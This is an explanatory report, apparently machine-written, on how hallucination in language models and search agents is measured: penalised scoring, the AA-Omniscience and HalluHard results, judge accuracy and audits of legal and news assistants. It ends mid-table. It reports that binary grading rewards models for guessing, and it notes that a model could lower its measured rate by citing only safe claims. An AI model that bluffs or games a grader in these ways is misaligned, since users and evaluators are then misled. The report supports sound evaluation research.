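Two-way grading rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams for the same reason. They argue that hallucinations survive the later stages of training largely because developers optimise models for benchmarks scored this way. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit on a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

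They propose to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. The evaluator picks a confidence threshold *t*, between 0 and 1. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score of an answer with probability *p* of being right is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

Answering raises the model's expected score if *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) and rearranging gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The −*pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model gains from answering only if its confidence *p* exceeds the threshold *t*.

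A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) At *t* = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain, because answering would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because it would score 0.2 points on average. Setting *t* to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong scoring.

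Penalties of this kind are common in human exams, including several Indian entrance exams and older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues stress that the instructions should state the threshold. If they do, the best strategy at every *t* is to answer whenever confidence exceeds *t*. If they don't, models can't adapt to the penalty, so cautious models do well when it is heavy and bold models do well when it is light.

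### A worked example

Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 35 wrongly, and withholds an answer to the other 5. Model B answers 45 correctly and 5 wrongly, and withholds an answer to the other 50.

| Measure | Calculation for A | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60/100 | 60% | 45% | A |
| F-score | 2 × 0.60/1.95 | 61.5% | 60.0% | A |
| Accuracy when answering | 60/95 | 63.2% | 90.0% | B |
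| Errors per question | 35/100 | 35% | 5% | B |
| Errors among questions not answered correctly | 35/40 | 87.5% | 9.1% | B |
| Penalised score, t = 0.5 | 60 − 35 × 1 | 25 | 40 | B |
| Penalised score, t = 0.75 | 60 − 35 × 3 | −45 | 30 | B |

The ranking changes at *t* = 1/3, where a wrong answer loses half a point and both models score 42.5. Model A gave 15 more right answers than B and 30 more wrong ones. If A did as well as B on the questions B answered, its 45 extra answers had a one in three chance of being right, and they raised its score only when *t* was below 1/3.

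A model that always says "I don't know" would make no errors and score 0 at *t* = 0.75, beating model A by 45 points. The evaluator should therefore report accuracy next to any measure of errors, or publish the counts of right, wrong and withheld answers so that readers can calculate the rest.

The share of errors among questions not answered correctly can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model B now correctly answers 40 of the 50 questions on which it used to withhold an answer, and still makes the same five mistakes. It now has 85 right, 5 wrong and 10 withheld, so its rate rises from 9.1% (5/55) to 33.3% (5/15). The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of withholding one when it lacks the right answer, not how often a user will see an error.

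### AA-Omniscience

This share of errors is the "hallucination rate" in AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. In its first version, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An answer can be correct, partial, incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines three measures, which amount to

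accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions.

The net score is the penalised score at *t* = 0.5, since a wrong answer cancels out a right one.

Scores have risen fast. When the test came out, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8, and only two other models were above zero. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on that leaderboard, at 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably knows little and declines to answer nearly every question.

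In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the set with version 1.1, dropping the public questions and those that most models already answered correctly, adding new ones and revising ambiguous or faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. Each model answers each question once, without tools, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* page. The change makes old and new figures hard to compare. Gemini 4 Argon's hallucination rate was 15% on the old set and 4% on the new one, while GPT-6 Astra's was nearly the same on both, at 51% and 50%.

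The table gives results on version 1.1 from late October and the start of November 2026. The figures marked ≈ and those in the last column are calculated from the published figures using the formulas above. Because the published figures are rounded, the last column could be off by several points.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors per question | Hallucination rate | Net score (t = 0.5) | Score at t = 0.75 |
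|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | ≈4.6% | 11% | 54 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | ≈65% | ≈17% | 50% | 48 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈69% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | ≈2.1% | 4% | 46 | 42 |

Fable 5.1 is the most accurate of the four, Carbon has the best net score and Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. At *t* = 0.9, where a wrong answer loses nine points, Argon would lead Carbon by about 29 to 17. These recalculations assume the models would have given the same answers under a heavier penalty, although a model told about the penalty might have withheld more. With 3,000 questions, chance alone can move a net score by about a point, so the difference between 48 and 46 means little, but Carbon's lead is probably real.

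Sources disagree on Carbon's hallucination rate. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives 4.2% "on factual questions" without a denominator, and attributes the figure to an update of version 1.1 on 7 November. Ten days earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) had put the rate at 11%. The lower figure could be a share of all questions, since 11% of the 42% that Carbon failed to answer correctly is about 4.6%. A mix-up with Argon seems more likely, because Voss calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly, and Argon had a rate of 4% and an accuracy of 48%. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) also presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, although Artificial Analysis ranked it second to Argon. It is safest to say that Carbon gave wrong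 answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right, or to nearly 5% of all questions.

### Does scoring explain the guessing?

Right-or-wrong scoring almost certainly favours guessing, but it may not be the main reason models guess. Leading developers compete on much the same benchmarks, yet the hallucination rates in the table range from 4% to about 69%. Developers evidently have a lot of freedom in how cautious they make a model.

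Google's choice lowered Argon's accuracy, as Kalai and colleagues would predict. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon's accuracy on the old version of AA-Omniscience was 50%, 13 points below GPT-6 Astra and 5 points below Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. With a penalty for errors, Argon scored 42 and Astra 43. Argon was probably less accurate than its predecessor because it had stopped guessing, not because it knew less, but a reader couldn't tell this from the accuracy scores alone.

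Preference training is another likely cause. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters tend to prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Training can then reward a model more for inventing something plausible than for admitting ignorance, however benchmarks are scored. The same paper notes that models systematically overestimate their chance of being right. This is a problem for the threshold rule, which works only if a model's confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers it holds with 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI result in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training and worse after reinforcement learning. An overconfident model may follow the stated rule and still lose points.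 This suggests that penalties are useful for measuring overconfidence, but that better scoring will not be enough to correct it.

There is also disagreement about where penalties belong. Kalai and colleagues want them in mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix faults in software. Artificial Analysis (2025) agrees that unpenalised scoring encourages models to attempt everything, but considers failed attempts useful in coding and unacceptable only on questions of fact. The distinction makes sense where errors are easy to detect. A bad software patch may fail its tests within minutes, while a reader has no easy way to notice an invented date. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the likely harm, which varies by user and application, but they argue that a stated threshold makes grading objective even if the number is arbitrary. This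 makes the test fair, but an evaluator choosing a model still has to set a threshold that fits the application.

Rescoring existing tests also leaves out questions that have no answer key. *PhantomBench* (2026) points out that models invent most about rare, specialised concepts, for which there are often few verified answers. It asks about concepts that don't exist, so the grader knows that any confident description is false. The models behaved much the same on nonexistent concepts as on rare ones, so the substitute seems reasonable.

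Some leaderboards have begun to reward abstention. Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience 15 of the 100 points in its main index, 10 for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. By the figures in the table, Argon would earn about 9.6 of the 15 points and Fable 5.1 about 8.4, even though Fable's accuracy is 20 points higher. A model that never answered would earn 5. The company's Artificial Analysis Decision Index also includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline. These changes are small so far, and the main index still scores its own selection of questions from Humanity's Last Exam by accuracy alone.

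### Laboratories' figures, with and without search

Laboratories often publish their own hallucination rates, and may calculate them differently from Artificial Analysis. In the GPT-5 system card, the hallucination rate on SimpleQA is the share of all questions that a model answered wrongly, which was 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 75% for o4-mini. Artificial Analysis's formula would give 33% (26/78) and 99% (75/76).

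According to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google said in November 2026 that its new model Gemini 4 Neon had the lowest hallucination rate yet in internal tests of its coding tool, Antigravity. Without the questions, the definition of hallucination and the rate itself, nobody can compare this result with a rate on factual questions. The errors may also differ in kind, because work in a coding tool draws on files and tool outputs.

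Search affects scores more than the choice of formula does. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that a version of GPT-4o with web search answered 90% of SimpleQA correctly, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o alone. The questions were hard to answer from memory but easy to look up, so with search they mostly tested whether the agent could find and read a page. The 50% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience measures how often Opus 5.5 gave a wrong answer on questions it didn't answer correctly, with no means of checking, so it doesn't predict the rate for an agent with search.

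A useful comparison would give the same model the same questions with and without search, and report all three grades each time. Suppose search raises the number of right answers from 45 to 80 out of 100. If wrong answers fall from 5 to 2, search has improved both counts. If they rise from 5 to 15, the agent finds more answers but is also less likely to abstain, and a user who can't check the answers may be worse off. At *t* = 0.75, the score would rise from 30 to 74 in the first case and only to 35 in the second. Abstention under search needs separate tests with questions that no page can answer.

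### Getting easy questions right every time

All these scores can come from a single run, but a model that answers a question correctly once may fail on it the next time. Pass^4 gives credit only if all four attempts are right, unlike pass@4, which requires only one correct attempt. A model with a 97% chance of success on each independent attempt has a pass^4 of 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

Google DeepMind published a test built on this idea on 24 November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The strictest measure, family pass^4, requires a model to succeed consistently across repeated runs and versions.

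The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right in a single attempt. All five scored 100% under the lenient measure, which requires a model to succeed only once in a family. Under the strict measure, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The top scorer was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

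The results probably overstate how often leading models fail on everyday questions. The set includes an original prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts and reviewers found the failure absurd. Visual perception, which matters less for an agent that reads text, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The models also had no tools.

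Models are inconsistent even when they have tools. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) had agents answer 161 questions about scientific images three times each, with code execution and image inspection. Gemini 4 Carbon led by answering 103 questions correctly in all three runs, two more than GPT-6 Astra. Models differed much more in how many questions they solved every time than in how many they solved at least once.

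An evaluator of search agents can combine repeated runs with three-way grading with little extra effort, though each repeat adds to the cost of running the agent. Suppose an agent runs four times on each of two questions. On the first, it answers correctly twice and withholds twice. On the second, it answers correctly twice and wrongly twice. Its average accuracy is 50% on both, but it gives users wrong answers only on the second. At *t* = 0.75, it averages 0.5 points per run on the first question and −1 on the second. Repetition can also reveal guessing without an answer key, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that an answer is correct, because a model that has learned a false date may repeat it every time.

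## Checking long answers claim by claim against their sources

A short answer gets one grade, but an answer of several paragraphs usually mixes true and false statements. If three of an agent's twenty statements are false, neither "right" nor "wrong" describes the whole answer accurately. Evaluators therefore split a long answer into claims, check each one against a source and report the share that fails. This shows which statements failed and why, but the share depends on how the evaluator splits the answer, which claims count and how much of each source the judge reads.

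### From an answer to a rate

The procedure has four steps.

1. Split. A language model rewrites the answer as atomic claims, each of which states one fact and makes sense on its own. "He recorded it in London and Bombay" becomes two claims, with the names of the musician and the album filled in.
2. Find the source. If the claim has a citation, the evaluator opens the cited page. Otherwise the evaluator searches the web or a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.
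3. Judge. A person or an LLM judge decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether it supports the claim.
4. Count. The hallucination rate is the number of failed claims divided by the number of claims checked.

Suppose a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, and the agent replies:

> *Wonderwall Music* came out in Britain on 1 November 1968. Harrison recorded part of it in Bombay. It reached number 12 in the British chart, and Harrison later called it his favourite album.

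The agent cites an encyclopedia page for the first three claims and a magazine interview from 1975 for the last.

| Claim | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The album came out in Britain on 1 November 1968 | Yes | Yes, in the first sentence | Grounded |
| Harrison recorded part of it in Bombay | Yes | Yes, far down the page | Grounded |
| It reached number 12 in the British chart | Yes | No, the album never entered that chart | Hallucinated |
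| Harrison later called it his favourite album | No | No | Hallucinated |

Two of the four claims fail, so the rate is 50%. The claim about the chart position is a content failure because the page is real but doesn't support it. The last claim is a reference failure because the agent invented the interview, and it is also a content failure because a nonexistent source can't support it.

The rate depends on how the splitter divides the answer into claims. If it had left the last sentence whole, one claim in three would have failed, a rate of 33%. Splitting can also change what a claim means, for example by dropping "may have" from "Harrison may have recorded part of it in Bombay". An evaluator who compares models should use the same splitter for all of them and check some of its output against the original answers.

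### FActScore, RAGAS and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) established the method with *FActScore*, which splits model-written biographies into atomic facts and measures the share that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time. *RAGAS* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) adapts the method to RAG systems by checking claims against the passages the system retrieved, so the evaluator needs no reference answer. It separately scores whether the answer and the passages are relevant to the question.

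Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) extended the method to the open web in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. For each claim, their judge, SAFE, writes a Google query and reads the results, repeating this up to five times. It then decides whether the results support the claim. They also published LongFact, a set of prompts on many topics that call for long answers.

Leading models now make few errors on these tests. OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of about 1% for gpt-5-thinking with browsing, on both LongFact and the FActScore biographies. Without browsing, it found rates between 1.1% and 3.7%. Such figures need a date as well as a definition, because laboratories may revise them later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reported that OpenAI changed several of GPT-6 Astra's evaluation results after announcing the model on 3 September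 2026.

The rates are low partly because the older tests ask easy questions, mostly about people and topics that the web covers well. On HalluHard, a newer test that covers obscure subjects and requires citations, GPT-5-thinking had a hallucination rate of 64.8% without search.

### How HalluHard works

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, wrote 950 opening questions in four domains and had experts review them.

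- Legal cases (250 questions). Most come from an earlier audit of legal research tools. A language model wrote another 50 from past California bar exams, and a law student checked them.
- Research questions (250). GPT-5-mini wrote these from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half the papers had between 5 and 30 citations, and the other half had more than 1,000.
- Medical guidelines (250). GPT-5-mini wrote exam-style questions from guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England.
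- Coding (200). These ask for help in Python, R, Scala or Elixir.

Each question begins a conversation. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so every conversation contains three answers. Each question comes with an instruction to cite a source for every fact the model states.

The judge first extracts the claims that have citations. For each claim it runs up to five searches, and after each search it can open about two web pages and one PDF. It stops searching when it has enough evidence and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If it can't reach a verdict, it passes the claim to a model with its own web search. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is incorrect or the source doesn't support the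 claim.

The standard is strict. In the legal domain, a citation with the wrong year fails even if the judge can tell which case the model meant, and a claim that its source supports only in part fails too. A true statement can therefore count as a hallucination, as it could for Maynez and colleagues. But if a model writes that it would need to check a source, the judge counts that as an abstention, not an error. This strictness is another reason the rates are so much higher than on the older tests.

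Code seldom comes with citations, so in the coding domain the judge reads the whole answer. It looks for nonexistent packages and imports, and for calls that use invented functions or arguments. One example is `pandas.read_jsonl`, a plausible-sounding function that the pandas library doesn't have. A single such error makes the whole answer count as hallucinated.

To save money, Fan and colleagues graded answers to only 100 of the 250 questions in each of the first three domains, and only up to five randomly chosen claims from each answer. This gave at most 1,500 claims per domain for each model. In coding, they graded all 600 answers.

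### How often the judge is right

Two postgraduate students extracted just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions and graded each one by hand, which took about ten hours because they had to understand the papers first. Fan and colleagues then compared three automatic judges with the students' consensus.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
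| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges checked whether a source exists about as reliably as a person. Deciding whether the source supports the claim is harder, and the judges agreed with the students on this less often than the students agreed with each other.

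SAFE is probably weak on content because it reads only snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. A snippet of the encyclopedia page would probably include the album's release date but not the recording session in Bombay, so SAFE could mark a true claim as unsupported. It could also accept a false claim if an ambiguous snippet seemed to confirm it. The remedy is to open the full text, as HalluHard's judge does. That judge took about as long as the OpenAI model with web search and cost about a third as much.

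There is still little evidence that reading full texts makes a judge more accurate. HalluHard's judge scored 6.1 percentage points higher than SAFE on content, a difference of about seven claims out of 120. Chance could account for much of that difference, because the sample is small and claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. The students checked only research questions, so their results are weak evidence of how well the judge reads court decisions or medical guidelines.

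If the judge's 12% error rate on content applies equally to good and bad claims, a model with no hallucinations would have a measured hallucination rate of 12%. By the same correction as for short answers, a measured rate of 30% would mean a true rate of about 24%. In practice, the judge is unlikely to make both kinds of mistake equally often. If it mostly fails good claims because it can't find the supporting passage, the true rate would be below 24%, but if it mostly passes bad claims, the true rate would be above 30%.

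Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out and make a judge look better than it is. Min and colleagues reported an error of under 2% for their automatic judge, but this was the difference between its overall score for a model and the human graders' score, so the judge could still have been wrong about many individual claims. Wei and colleagues found that SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 individual facts. When they reviewed 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76. Low agreement can therefore come from careless annotators as well as from a poor judge.

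Evaluators can correct the measured rate for judge error by having people grade a sample of claims from every model and every domain, counting wrongly failed and wrongly passed claims separately. At the students' pace, grading 100 claims would take about eight hours, while grading all 1,500 claims for one model in one domain would take about 125 hours. Regrading part of the sample with a judge from another developer is also worthwhile, because HalluHard's judge, GPT-5-mini, comes from the same family as several of the models it grades.

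### What search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking. The table gives hallucination rates.

| Domain | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
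| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average and lowered GPT's by more than a quarter. With search, the two models had the best results of the 17 configurations in the study. Both models are from late 2025 and have successors, so these rates are probably out of date. The averages also combine coding figures, which count whole answers, with figures that count claims. In the three domains with citations, the averages with search were 30.6% for Opus and 45.7% for GPT.

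With search, Opus's rate rose slightly in coding and GPT's rose slightly in law. Both increases are small enough to be chance, so they show no benefit from search, but they don't show harm either. Search can help with code questions, since GPT's rate on them fell by half. Opus may have searched less often when it wrote code, because the researchers used the developers' default settings, which let the model decide whether to search.

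On the research questions, search cut reference failures by about four fifths for both models, and content failures by 65% for Opus and 30% for GPT. The share of Opus's claims with a reference failure fell from 38.6% without search to 7.0% with it, and the share with a content failure fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%.

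Many of the content failures are claims with invented references. To find how often a model misreports a source that exists, one can subtract the reference failure rate from the overall hallucination rate, which leaves the claims with a correct reference but unsupported content.

| Research questions | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
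| All hallucinated claims | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Reference wrong or invented | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Reference right, content unsupported | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
| Unsupported share of claims with a right reference | 74% | 24% | 66% | 49% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published figures. Search made GPT cite real papers, but about 46 of every 100 claims still misreported a real paper, almost the same as without search. With search, Opus invented fewer references and also misreported real papers less often. Search therefore mostly eliminates invented references, but its effect on misreported content depends heavily on the model.

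Fan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results, so a model might see only a title and summary and fill in the details itself. GPT also cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read. The judge may add to the difference, since it has to find the supporting passage in a long paper and sees only about 1,500 words when it decides. An agent can also open the right page and fail to use it, but detecting this requires looking at the run step by step.

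The errors that remain with search are harder for a user to spot than those made without it. A program that only checks whether each cited source exists would catch about a quarter of Opus's hallucinated claims with search (7.0 of 29.6) and about an eighth of GPT's (6.4 of 52.6), so someone has to read the sources to find the rest.

### Long conversations and obscure facts

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns of a conversation in the legal, research and medical domains. Fan and colleagues think that models build on their own mistakes, since each answer takes the whole conversation as input. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of the 166 wrong references from its first answers, or about 20%. The other models they checked repeated between 4% and 13%. Most wrong references were not repeated, so repetition is probably only part of the cause. The follow-up questions may also have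 been harder, because they asked for more detail.

In coding, hallucination rates fell with each turn. A typical conversation began with a request to build something and moved on to fixing one function, which left the model less room to make things up. The effect of a longer conversation therefore depends on how the questions change, and evaluators should report each turn separately. A single-turn test would have made the models look better in three of the domains and worse in coding.

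A model that often abstains on short questions won't necessarily be careful in long answers. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, at 28%, according to Artificial Analysis. On HalluHard its rate was 79.5%, the highest of the three Claude models. The two tests calculate the rate differently. They also require different kinds of caution, since a model can decline to answer a short question but has to identify the doubtful sentences within a long answer.

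To see when models abstain, Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions, some about real but little-known paintings and papers and others about invented ones. Models abstained more often when the item didn't exist, and made up more about the obscure real ones. One explanation is that a model has seen traces of an obscure paper in its training data, enough to prompt a guess, but nothing about an invented one. *PhantomBench*, which asked about concepts rather than named works, found no such gap. The disagreement is unresolved, so a test with invented items may underestimate how much a model makes up about rare but real ones.

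Longer reasoning helped less consistently than search did. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell again to 25.7% at high effort. Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at the three settings tested. Both models cited more sources when they reasoned longer. GPT-5.2's graded claims drew on 920 different references at high effort, up from 647 without reasoning.

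### What the rate leaves out

A per-claim hallucination rate doesn't show how many errors an answer contains. An answer with 10 claims and a 30% rate has three errors, while one with 40 claims and a 20% rate has eight. HalluHard grades at most five claims per answer, which keeps long answers from dominating the average, but readers can't work out the total number of errors from the resulting rate. Reporting the average number of claims per answer next to the rate solves this with little extra work.

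Omitted facts don't count either. A model can lower its rate by writing less, and an answer with one safe claim has a rate of zero. Wei and colleagues addressed this by choosing a number *K* of facts that a reader would want. If an answer has *S* supported claims out of *N*, its precision is *S*/*N* and its recall is *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1. Their score is the harmonic mean of the two,

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

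Suppose *K* is 10. An answer with three claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 30%, so it scores 46%. An answer with twelve claims, nine of them supported, has a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%, so it scores higher, at 82%, despite its three unsupported claims.

This score treats all facts as equally useful, so an answer can make up for omitting an essential fact by including trivial ones. On medical or legal questions, an expert can instead list the facts that any good answer must contain, before seeing the models' answers, and then check how many each answer includes. This takes expert time for every question, but the same list can be used for every model.

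Claims without citations can also go unchecked. HalluHard's extractor takes only claims with a cited source, because otherwise the judge has nothing to open. A model could therefore lower its measured hallucination rate by citing sources only for the claims most likely to be correct. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims and cites sources for eight, and one of those eight claims fails the check. The rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. If the evaluator also searches the web for evidence on the other 12 and finds no support for five, the rate for the whole answer is 6/20, or 30%. It is best to report both rates and the share of claims with citations, here 40%.

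The judge also can't grade a claim when a technical fault stops it from opening the source. If the unreadable pages are mostly of one kind, the remaining claims are no longer representative. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links Gemini returned. An evaluator can report the number of ungraded claims for each model and have a person check a sample of those claims.

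A claim that matches its source passes this check even if the source is wrong. To catch these errors, the judge can also grade each claim for truth against an independent source. For laws, prices and office holders, the judge also needs to check that the source is still current. Adding the second grade roughly doubles the work, so an evaluator on a small budget might do it only for claims that could cause harm.

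*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal research tool that explained American abortion law using the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The case is real and did set that standard, but the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022.

### Audits of products in use

Magesh and colleagues had people grade the answers by hand, as did several other groups that audited publicly available products. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC studied news answers in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots on civic questions in 2026, and its first report on those tests was *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

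| Audit | Sample | What the graders looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 202 legal questions to three legal research tools and GPT-4 | False statements, and sources that don't support the statement they are cited for | 17% to 33% of the legal tools' answers, 43% of GPT-4's |
| EBU and BBC | Over 3,000 answers from four assistants in 14 languages | Significant problems with accuracy, sources, opinion presented as fact, or missing context | 45% of answers |
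| Full Fact | 22 questions, repeated daily over ten weeks | Factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility | Many reliable answers, with recurring faults |

Magesh and colleagues graded every answer for correctness and grounding. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source for something the source doesn't support. They counted it as accurate only if it was both correct and grounded, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no proper support.

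Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65% of the questions and hallucinated on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on 17%, but its rate was low largely because it failed to give complete answers to more than 60% of the questions.

All three products retrieve legal documents before they answer, and LexisNexis had advertised linked citations free of hallucinations. Such a promise can be true of the links and still give false reassurance about the answers. In one case, Westlaw's tool attributed a made-up statement to the federal bankruptcy rules. The rules are real, so checking only that the reference exists would not have caught the error. Two years later, HalluHard also found answers that cited real sources for claims those sources didn't support.

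The questions were harder than most that a lawyer would ask. Some tested recent changes in the law and others contained a false premise, so the rates don't predict how often a tool fails in ordinary work. The tools have also changed since the tests in 2024. But the ranking is still informative. GPT-4 without a legal database did worse than every tool that had one, so retrieval reduced hallucination but didn't eliminate it.

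In the EBU and BBC study, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in mid-2025. They told the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material where possible, then graded the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with missing, misleading or wrong attributions in 31% of answers. Major factual errors, including outdated information, appeared in 20%, and some answers had both problems. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current Pope after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing.

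The graders were professionals who knew the subject, but they may have been severe about attribution because they work for organisations whose material the assistants use and could see which assistant had written each answer. The 20% with major factual errors is probably the better figure for accuracy, and the 45% is probably better for whether an answer met journalistic standards.

These percentages can't be compared directly with HalluHard's, because HalluHard grades individual claims, while an audit of whole answers counts an answer as faulty if any part of it is. If an answer has ten claims and each independently has a 6% chance of a serious fault, the chance of at least one is 46% (1 − 0.94¹⁰), which is close to the EBU and BBC's figure. At HalluHard's failure rate of about 30% for Opus with search, an answer with five claims has an 83% chance of containing at least one failure (1 −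 0.7⁵), again assuming independence. Real errors tend to cluster in the same answers, so the true figure is probably lower. If evaluators publish both the share of failed claims and the share of answers with any failure, readers can compare their results with either kind of study.

Fact checkers and data scientists at Full Fact asked chatbots the same questions every day, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers, and annotated the answers by hand. Repeating the questions can reveal inconsistencies that a single round of grading can't. The audit covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. None of them repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive questions, but they sometimes presented old figures or policies as current and attributed claims to sources unevenly. In a handful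 of cases chatbots failed to give consistent answers, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Some models also gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied to all four nations. Checking claims one by one can easily miss this error. Suppose a user in Scotland asks what a prescription costs, and the agent gives the charge for England and cites an official page about it. The page exists and supports the amount, but prescriptions are free in Scotland. A judge can catch the error only if the claim it checks includes the place, or if the list of required facts includes the differences between the nations.

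A correct page on the web doesn't ensure a correct answer either. Full Fact (2026) had earlier asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars and the royal family. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity published articles on the same claims. After publication, a model could have gone wrong by not searching, missing the article or trusting another page, and grading the final answer doesn't show which of these happened.

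## Measuring whether the agent searches when it should

Accuracy scores can hide poor decisions about whether to search, because an agent often still answers correctly after a needless search and sometimes guesses correctly after skipping a useful one. Evaluators therefore score the decision to search separately from the answer, which requires them to determine which questions a search could have helped with.

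### The search-decision table

In *AdaSearch*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) label a question "search not needed" if the model answers it correctly without searching and "search needed" if it doesn't. They then compare these labels with whether the agent searched. Suppose an agent can answer 40 of 100 questions from memory, and it searches on 15 of those 40 and on 55 of the other 60.

| | The agent didn't search | The agent searched |
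|---|---|---|
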